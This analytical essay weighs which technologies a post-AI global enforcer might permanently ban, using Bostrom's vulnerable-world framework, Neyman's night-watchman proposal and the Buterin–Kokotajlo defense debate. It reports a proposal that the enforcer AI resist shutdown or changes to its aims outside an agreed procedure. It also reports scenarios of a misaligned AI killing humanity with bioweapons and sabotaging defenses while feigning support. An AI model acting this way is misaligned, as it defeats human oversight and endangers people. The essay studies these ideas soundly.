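# Which non-AI technologies a global enforcer might have to ban after advanced AI

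## What a permanent prohibition list is for, and who would enforce it

Some proposals for a stable world after advanced AI would give one global authority the power to prevent a few acts anywhere on Earth, and little other power. This authority, or enforcer, might be an AI system or a treaty body run by people. Its prohibition list is the set of technologies and activities it must prevent everywhere. Rival AI systems are an obvious first entry, but the rest of the list is much less settled. The candidates include engineered pathogens, nuclear explosives, drone swarms, and things nobody has yet built, such as mirror bacteria (bacteria made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life).

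A ban of this kind would cover every country and have no planned end, which makes it more drastic than an export control or an ordinary arms treaty. The case for considering it rests on a hypothesis about technology in general.

### Invention as a draw from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. No one can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

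To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which is very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

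Szilard would first try secrecy, but he could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, which would spread the knowledge. If the US government then closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, some would guess correctly, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. The remaining option is to remove the ingredients, which are metal, glass and batteries. Civilization needs metal, so a government would have to outlaw glass and seize batteries, but glass shards would remain for decades and some people would hide their batteries. In the optimistic ending, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and police raids, while in the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody left can build a bomb.

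The scarcity of fissile material spared the real world from this. Fissile material is a chokepoint, something that a dangerous project needs and that governments can control. Nobody arranged for it to be scarce, and the next dangerous invention may not have a chokepoint.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes the story. It holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means at least the death of 15 percent of humanity or an economic collapse of similar gravity. The default condition has three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global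 governance cannot dependably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1, easy mass destruction. A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
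- Type-2a, incentives to strike first. Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have reasons to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
- Type-2b, many small harms that add up. A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
- Type-0, hidden accident risk. People adopt a technology in the belief that its benefits outweigh its costs, and it devastates civilization by accident.

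An enforcer would need different powers against each type of danger. Type-1 dangers come from individuals, so stopping them takes preventive policing, in the extreme case real-time surveillance of everybody. Type-2a dangers come from governments, so stopping them takes power over states, which domestic policing does not provide. Some biological threats would require both powers, because one country that declined to police its laboratories would endanger all the others. Many Type-2b harms build up slowly, and a few offenders can be tolerated, so taxes and penalties after the fact may be enough. A prohibition list is weakest against Type-0 dangers, because nobody can list them before noticing them.

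Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He rejects halting all technological development as a response, because that would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, and the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up a few especially dangerous lines of development.

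He also notes that vulnerabilities can be temporary. "Easy nukes" would stop being a vulnerability if a later technology made it affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent. A permanent ban therefore needs evidence that protection will remain unavailable, which is much harder to get than evidence of danger today.

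### The night watchman

The hypothesis supports only a narrow authority. As Bostrom describes it, the world would need to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states when failure would mean devastation, but not to make states cooperate on anything else.

Eric Neyman (2025) proposed a concrete version of this kind of authority in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. "Night watchman" is Robert Nozick's term in political philosophy for a minimal state that only protects people from violence and theft and keeps the monopoly on force it needs to continue doing so. Neyman applies the idea to countries instead of citizens. He assumes that developers have learned to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, that the United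 States and China are racing toward superintelligence, and that the two countries could build a treaty around the night watchman.

The night watchman's central duties would be to stop countries from invading one another, prevent large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that could overpower it. National police would still handle single murders and other ordinary crimes. If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, the night watchman would first warn Russia that the attempt would fail. If the warning did not work, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would carry out only the surveillance these duties required. Neyman thinks bioterrorism would be harder to watch for than an invasion, but guesses that it would still not be very hard.

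He adds other duties, including blocking premature claims to outer space and stopping extortion in negotiations between countries. One reader of the post doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and thought the extra duties would make the plan fail. Another called a global monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism".

The night watchman would resist every attempt to shut it down or alter its aims, except through a procedure its founders agreed on in advance. Neyman suggests that changing its duties, or retiring it, should take a consensus of the world's major powers. The rules should not name those powers, because the United States and China may not be important countries a century from now. Requiring consensus would stop any one power from loosening the prohibition list, but it would also let any one power block a new ban or the repeal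 of an obsolete one.

Neyman names only two items for the list, bioterrorism and rival superintelligences, and otherwise writes of catastrophes in general. He mentions nuclear war as a danger of the period but doesn't say whether the night watchman should dismantle existing arsenals. A commenter on the post proposed banning only self-replicating weapons, a rule that would cover engineered organisms and self-copying nanotechnology.

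A later version of the idea, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, would put a copy of the enforcer aboard every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star. The code would be short: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. Voters could add prohibitions later. Delaney and Taylor warn that a code that is too broad and too hard to change may close off moral and social progress, but that if it is too thin, rogue actors will find loopholes. They would probably oppose their own scheme without strong guarantees that the system could enforce only the narrow code.

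Neyman allows for the enforcer to be a single AI system, several systems with separate jobs (one of them biological protection), or a conventional treaty. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the US and Chinese governments act themselves and delay superintelligence until 2040. A treaty body would still need a prohibition list, but it might have to keep the list shorter because it would have less power than a superintelligence and would be easier to correct.

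### Why advanced AI makes the question urgent

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The comparison understates the difficulty because it speeds up political decisions as well as technology, whereas people, legislatures and treaty negotiations would mostly keep their old pace.

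The argument that this could happen starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025 the two philosophers estimated that the total cognitive labor of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This difference matters little while AI does a small part of the world's research, but once AI's share rivals the human share, total research effort grows much faster.

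To work out how large a jump a century in a decade would take, they use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated work, because twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. For technology to advance at ten times its usual rate, S must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that rate for ten years while ideas get harder to find, S must then grow by 40 percent a year, another factor of about 29. The total increase is roughly 620-fold. The low projection for the decade after AI matches human researchers is a ten-million-fold increase, enough in this model for more than 300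 years of progress at the usual rate.

The model leaves out laboratories, machinery and experiments that nobody can hurry, such as drug trials in human patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of their low projection. They credit Phil Trammell with a harder objection, that progress may rise only with the logarithm of research effort if most of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then speed up progress little more than tenfold, and less once the easy ideas had gone. They accept that the case is no longer clear on those assumptions, but overall they think at least a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Forethought's *Our research* summarizes a paper by their colleague Tom Davidson, in which he concludes that the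 supply of training data would slow such an acceleration but not prevent it.

Progress would speed up most where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation, as in computational biology, and least where they depend on long or expensive trials, as in drug development. Designing a harmful organism could therefore speed up more than testing a medicine against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee weapons such as new pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, nuclear arsenals far larger than today's, and the products of atomically precise manufacturing (a hypothetical way of building things by placing molecules exactly). They stress that the same progress can also provide protection.

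The speed is also a reason to draw up a list in advance. International agreements take years or decades to negotiate, and Bostrom points out that there might be only days, or even hours, of warning before a black ball came into use.

### Suppression or defense

One view is that some technologies are too dangerous for anyone to have and that the world has to suppress them everywhere. The main argument for this view concerns the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even if they died doing it. Threatening to punish them afterwards would not deter them. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the ban has to hold in every country, including those that object to it on grounds of liberty or sovereignty. The argument holds even if very few people are dangerous, provided the technology gives each of them enough power to cause such a catastrophe.

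The opposing view is that AI will strengthen defenders as well as attackers, and that most such bans will prove unnecessary. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for this view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one branch of the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI system exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the attacker gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argues that with better air filtering, faster detection and stronger immunity, such an attack would probably fail at least in part. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He also disputes the assumption that a vulnerable world needs a hegemon with universal surveillance, because a powerful AI could subvert the hegemon's defenses and use them to attack.

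This argument applies only partly to bans. The likelihood of partial failure may well deter an AI that could lose a strong position, but a doomsday cult has no such position to lose. Vitalik also excludes mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones from his biological argument, and offers little more than an intuition that people could defend against them. He doesn't oppose every prohibition, since he favors a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware.

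Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that protecting people from a threat is better than policing it wherever there is a choice. But he argues that sometimes there is no choice. Societies hunt down murderers, for example, because protecting everyone with body armor would not be feasible. He would decide case by case, and he wants international coordination rather than a single dominant power. The remaining dispute is over which technologies leave no feasible defense.

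### The order of decisions

Deciding whether a technology belongs on the list starts with a threshold for how much harm it must make possible, and how easily, before a permanent worldwide ban is worth considering. Many dangerous things will fall below that threshold. For those above it, the next question is whether defense could replace a ban. That depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to cause a given harm with those needed to prevent it. The remaining candidates need separate examination, because a pathogen, a uranium enrichment plant and a drone factory differ in what an inspector can see and in what honest users would lose. Drafting the prohibition, with its exemptions and terms of review, makes sense only after that examination. The last step is to assess the burden of enforcement, which can still rule out a ban. If an enforcer could uphold a ban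 only by watching every laboratory and kitchen in the world, the surveillance might be more dangerous than the technology.

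## How destructive and how easy a technology must be to qualify

The bar for a permanent worldwide ban should be high, or the list will include technologies that ordinary laws and treaties can handle. One possible bar is Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, which is the death of 15 percent of humanity (roughly 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

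No event in modern history has come close to this level of destruction. According to Bostrom, 15 percent of humanity is more than double the combined share that died in the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Covid-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths over three years, a quarter of one percent of humanity.

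Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction. He wants to know how much harm would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government, and a nuclear holocaust would be enough for many people who dislike both. One could argue for a lower threshold on the same grounds, since he thinks even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. But a lower threshold would mean banning more technologies, which would give the enforcer more reasons to watch people.

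### Ease and destructiveness together

Bostrom's rule for dangers from individuals and small groups (Type-1 in his typology) is that a technology qualifies if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The more destructive a single use is, the harder it can be to carry out and still qualify.

Bostrom imagines a case called "moderately easy nukes", in which five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so the technology might not qualify. In another case, "moderately easy bio-doom", the same group could instead spend the year producing a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. That technology does qualify, because only one group in the world has to succeed. Bostrom expects that civilization would then be destroyed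 within a few years.

The other end of the scale is a city-destroying bomb that any individual can make. A single bomber could not devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and moving them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. The danger is that hundreds of people could each bomb a city without coordinating.

### The expected-harm model

The rule becomes easier to apply as a pair of multiplications:

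expected attacks = people able × share willing × chance of success

expected deaths = expected attacks × deaths per attack

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause such destruction. In today's population of about 8.2 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If all of them had the means and succeeded, each would have to kill only about 150,000 people on average for the total to reach 15 percent of humanity.

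The table applies the model to three of his cases. Only the willing share comes from Bostrom; the other inputs are illustrative round numbers.

| Case | People able | Share willing | Chance of success | Expected attacks | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | 8.2 billion | 1 in a million | 50% | 4,100 | 500,000 | 2 billion |
| Moderately easy nukes | 10 million, in teams of five | 1 in a million | 50% | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
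| Moderately easy bio-doom | 10 million, in teams of five | 1 in a million | 50% | 1 | 2 billion | 2 billion |

In the two "moderately easy" cases, ten million people have the skills and ten of them are willing, enough for two teams if they find each other. One team succeeds. The nuclear device kills 50,000 people, far below the threshold, while the biological agent kills 2 billion.

The model is crude and overstates total deaths from easy nukes, because thousands of bombers would often pick the same cities. The two cases that pass also differ in how predictable the outcome is, which expected deaths don't show. Easy nukes would almost certainly produce something close to the average outcome, but bio-doom, with an average of one attack, could produce none, one or several. If attacks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. A useful test therefore includes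 both expected deaths and the chance that the technology pushes the world past the threshold.

The model also fits individuals much better than governments. When only a few states can build a weapon, the share willing to use it depends on their incentives in a crisis, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply.

### Why permanence raises the stakes

A risk that looks tolerable in any one year may be intolerable for an arrangement with no end date. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is p and stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years is

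1 − (1 − p)^t

If the yearly chance p is 0.1 percent, the cumulative chance is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over 1,000 years. Keeping the risk over 1,000 years below 1 percent would require p to be no more than about one in 100,000.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how long a technological civilization lasts, on Earth or elsewhere. Its model has two inputs: the number of people able to end the civilization and the yearly chance that each of them does so. If a million people have the ability and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. According to the paper, biotechnology could raise the number of people with this ability from a handful to thousands or millions.

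The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never falls. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent a year but halves every 50 years as protection improves. The total risk is then only about 7 percent, however long civilization lasts. A permanent ban is much harder to justify for such a technology.

### How much the number of attackers matters

An alternative to banning a technology is to reduce the number of people who would misuse it. Bostrom thinks that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

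Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. If an invention makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he treats the true figure as roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior, an estimate made before any evidence comes in that gives each tenfold step the same probability.

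The number of attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people varies just as widely. It is about 1,200 if each attacker kills a million people, about 120 if each kills ten million, and only one or two at the top of the range. A residual of either 8,200 or 4,100 people is more than enough in all of these cases. Halving the residual from 8,200 to 4,100 matters only if the number needed lies between those two figures. If that number could be anything from 1 to 8,200, the range covers about 3.9 tenfold steps, and halving the residual removes 0.3 of a step. This is just under 8 percent of the range, in line with Bostrom's estimate.

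Deciding on a ban therefore doesn't require a precise count of would-be attackers. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the answer, although one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand does. The prior is a judgment, and evidence about a particular technology should replace it. For example, if a technology could kill a million people per attack but almost certainly no more, devastation would take over a thousand successful attackers, so their number would matter a great deal.

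Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom pays too little attention to who these people are. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many members of the residual. He recommends deradicalization, and warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which creates more people who want to destroy the world. His main evidence is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death, so his argument is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding. It also matters less because, by Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the residual would raise the risk only slightly.

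Bostrom sees motives mattering more in one situation, when a new technology at first needs special equipment and training, so that only the staff of certain laboratories can use it. Screening those people could noticeably lower the risk for several years, until the technology became easy enough for everyone else to use.

### How many people try, and how often they fail

The best public record of attempts is a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by non-state groups and individuals, most of them ideologically motivated. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 65 of those 284 are known to have killed anyone. The known deaths total 546, or about two per attack or attempted attack. The real toll is probably higher, because too little public information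 exists to count the dead in 28 of the attacks.

Most of the attackers used chemicals. Only 28 of the 284 attacks involved a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, which poisons its victims but cannot spread from person to person. Binder finds that the attackers generally had little chemical or biological skill. The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000. It surged when particular groups were active, including the cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017.

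Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example of an apocalyptic group with money and scientists, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried and failed to spray botulinum toxin. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons too, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. So the willing share is not zero, even among organized groups. But al-Qaeda steered its scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread between people. One likely reason is that a contagious disease would also have killed its own supporters.

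In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to quantify one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates that 0.01 per million of the general public would make a serious attempt in a given year if they were able to, and that 0.3 per million biologists with doctorates and laboratory training would. By comparison, the United States has 50 to 80 homicides per million people each year.

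Righetti's figures are yearly rates, so they have to be converted before they can be compared with Bostrom's one in a million, which is a share of people. If each attempt comes from a different person, Righetti's range adds up to between 0.4 and 12 people per million over a 40-year adult life. That is about the same size as Bostrom's estimate, although neither is based on much data.

The experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the motive to cause an epidemic is exceptionally rare, but disagreed about how rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs and assassinations are easier ways to get it. But doomsday cults and some extreme environmentalists might want an epidemic, and a lone attacker has fewer allies whom it could harm. Someone might even choose the method for its novelty. Al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks after at first doubting the plan because of its scale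 and complexity.

Public records also miss many attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, at least 30 times the public figure. Attempts can also come in waves, since one attack may inspire others.

Righetti's full model has the same structure as the one above, with more stages. He estimates that about 89,000 people today could engineer a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles. The chance that one of them attacks is about 1 percent a year, and an attack has about a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. In his simulations, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. Such an epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people,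 and the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates.

An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cause about 1/500 of the deaths needed to meet Bostrom's threshold. By this estimate, engineering known viruses did not qualify for a permanent ban under 2025 conditions. That could change if AI systems taught laboratory skills and helped plan attacks. Righetti estimates that this would raise the number of capable people to nearly a million and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1 percent. A far deadlier agent would matter even more because it would raise the number of deaths per attack, and past attacks with chemicals and toxins provide almost no evidence about that number.

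Past cases cast doubt on how soon Bostrom expects disaster in the bio-doom case. Righetti judges from them that, over 30 years, about two people with science degrees might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to. If half of such attempts succeeded, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 30 years rather than a few. However, easier methods would probably attract more attempts, and the difference hardly matters for a ban meant to last for centuries.

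### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

There is a historical argument that new technology does not make the world more vulnerable. From 1400 to 2013, war deaths per capita rose and fell sharply but showed almost no long-run trend. The rate was about as high in 1640, when armies fought on horseback and with swords, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Computing and biology seem to follow the same pattern. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks.

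One explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the land it has taken, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that favors attack may not change the balance of power much. On this view, anyone who predicts that the next technology will be different needs strong evidence.

War deaths are a poor measure of what a weapon can do, though, because they also depend on alliances, politics and the decision to fight. Governments become more careful as weapons become more destructive. In 1986 the nuclear powers held about 70,000 warheads, enough to devastate civilization, but these don't appear in the series because nobody fired them. A flat average over six centuries is also weak evidence about an event that might happen once. And the argument concerns armies, while Type-1 dangers come from individuals. One person with rapid-fire guns and explosives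 can kill many more people in a few minutes than a person with a sword could, and a suicide attacker who releases a disease has no territory to defend afterward.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that last point about individuals in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers or the like, as many people in technology claim. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. On the index of weapon lethality that Sandberg examined, lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and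 the heavier weapons need large support teams.

Kelly's claim is probably too strong. In 2015 a single co-pilot killed 149 other people by crashing a Germanwings airliner, which would have been hard to do alone with the tools of ancient Rome. But Hanson is right that there is little evidence of a general trend. This weakens the case for treating technology as a whole as increasingly dangerous more than it weakens the case against a particular technology, such as an organism that copies itself and so needs no support team to spread.

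Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It is a mistake to judge a technology by the worst use anyone can imagine, because almost anything looks intolerable by that standard. The same standard could also justify having no global enforcer, since one could become the worst tyranny imaginable. Hanson doubts that people can weigh such extreme and unlikely scenarios against each other. He also faults Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, writing that the downsides are already well known and that he does not mean to settle the overall balance, but anyone who writes a prohibition list has to settle it. The expected-harm model gives some protection against judging a technology only by its worst case, because it requires an estimate of how many people could and would carry out that case, as well as how bad it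 would be.

### Whether anyone can recognize a black ball in advance

The opposite mistake is to judge by the past record alone. *A toy model for technological existential risk* starts from Bostrom's urn and assumes we know only that no ball drawn so far has been black. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next ball is black after n harmless draws is 1/(n + 2). After 100 inventions that is about 1 percent, and after 10,000 it is about 0.01 percent.

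Estimating the chance that a new invention will end civilization from the record of past inventions depends on what counts as an invention, and no one has a good way to decide that. The estimate also gives a new kind of pathogen the same probability of ending civilization as a new kind of zipper. A record without such a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks, because a civilization that had invented something that destroyed it might have nobody left to make the estimate.

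Ćirković rejects the idea of a blind draw. Engineers develop a technology in many small steps, testing each one and justifying it from existing technologies. He therefore thinks people could map technologies, including ones not yet built, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They could then identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to how a car mechanic can tell which parts are likely to fail without knowing every part in detail.

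Bostrom partly agrees. He admits that differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones) makes no sense if the color of each ball comes as a complete surprise. A prohibition list also depends on having some clue to the color. Bostrom suggests imagining balls whose texture gives such a clue, with elastic bands between some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along.

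The map would be harder to make than Ćirković suggests. He answers those who call it impossible by citing experts who underestimated technology, such as Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that confident pessimists are often wrong, but they also show how badly experts can predict technology, and the map-makers would have to make such predictions. A detailed public map of the most dangerous inventions would also help anyone who wanted to build them.

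Judging some of the candidates still requires foresight. Mirror bacteria and atomically precise manufacturing do not exist, so nobody can misuse them today and no past attack has involved them. Any estimate of the deaths they could cause has to come from biology, chemistry and physics.

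## When AI-enabled defense can replace a ban

A ban is unnecessary if the world can make a technology's misuse survivable at an acceptable price. Defense also has some advantages over a ban. An air filter works whether a pathogen came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a government that cheated on a treaty, whereas a ban can fail if one violator goes undetected. Filters also don't require monitoring private laboratories or restricting honest researchers. The possibility of defense is the best argument for banning few technologies, but it depends on the protection arriving in time.

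### Getting protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can work even if nobody can stop a technology forever, because the order in which technologies arrive still matters. Protection should ideally come before the weapon. If it can't, a shorter gap between the two leaves less time for something to go wrong.

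Suppose a new technology carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every month until protection arrives. The total risk is about 21 percent if protection takes two years and about 11 percent if it takes one. Bostrom thinks delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter in some cases. He makes this point in reply to researchers who say somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't, and adds that their work would be a waste of money if it had no effect on when the discovery was made. He would hesitate to improve DNA synthesis machines, but would speed up work on outbreak monitoring and ways to detect secret weapons programs.

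Buterin developed a similar idea in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted all technology to progress faster, while Buterin wanted to speed up the technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean air and secure software. He called this approach "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralized, because he wants protection that doesn't put a single authority in charge.

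In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Buterin gave a political reason for favoring defense. He argued that island powers were more likely to value freedom, democracy and trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. The generalization is loose, since Britain and Japan also conquered empires. He added that attackers can have the advantage in one field without making the whole world unsafe. On that view, the lack of a good defense against one technology might justify banning it, but would not justify a long list of bans.

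### Buterin's case that defenders will keep up

In July 2025 Buterin applied this thinking to the biological attack in *AI 2027*, which kills most people within hours. He accepted the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument, but pointed out that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, a year before the attack. He argued that a world with such medicine should also be much better at preventing infection, and that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

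Buterin's rough numbers concern R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if protective measures push the average below one. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, within the range of 10 to 20 that he suggests. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 would bring it down to one or less, but dividing it by 10 would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading.

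The calculation also assumes that the measures reach everybody. Take a disease with an R0 of 15, and suppose that 80 percent of its transmission happens in places with full protection and the rest in places with none. The average number of new infections per case is then

15 × (0.2 + 0.8/18) ≈ 3.7

and the epidemic grows quickly. Stopping it would take protection covering about 99 percent of transmission. For a disease with an R0 of 3, about 71 percent would be enough. The required coverage therefore depends heavily on how contagious the worst plausible pathogen is.

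Buterin accepts that none of this would help if the leading AI controlled the defenses. He sets three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and they cannot all answer to the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. It must also have too little control over information to persuade people that they need no defense.

He thinks the first precondition depends on choices governments have yet to make. He expects defenders to eventually win against hackers, because developers will be able to use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. His evidence for this, a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, is thin. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI advisers that are nearly as capable as the persuader. Universal adoption would be hard on a short timetable, so he would accept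 equipping only politicians, civil servants and other key decision-makers.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo agrees that a trustworthy rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack, including a biological one, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to absorb, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028, leaving a few AI systems with the wrong goals to develop nearly all new technology, including defenses.

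Kokotajlo thinks that even if a rival survived, it would probably lose if it were six months behind. The leader could find a strategy that the rival had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that six months matters little if taking over and building defenses both require years of physical construction.

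The two sides partly disagree about how AI progress compounds. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. Suppose an AI's capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, and the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. When the follower reaches 10, the leader is at 110, so the ratio has risen from 1.1 to 11.

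Kokotajlo next objected that an untrustworthy AI could sabotage defense by making a show of funding many projects while neglecting the few that might stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas and treating any great idea missing from the AI's own list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could likewise list governance reforms that OpenAI has not made, but people would not agree that the omissions prove bad intent. He conceded that this would be different if everyone at the AI company distrusted the AI and supported defensive work.

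He also thinks Buterin's standard for success is too low. Even if a country such as France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still lose a war against the robots and drones that American and Chinese factories could produce. He doubts that decision-makers would have an AI adviser that was both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the persuader.

Kokotajlo concedes that real events would be messier than the clean strike in the scenario, which had to be short, and that slower AI progress would leave more time for defensive technology. He also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who would build the defenses and when, and predicted that the attempt would expose the difficulties.

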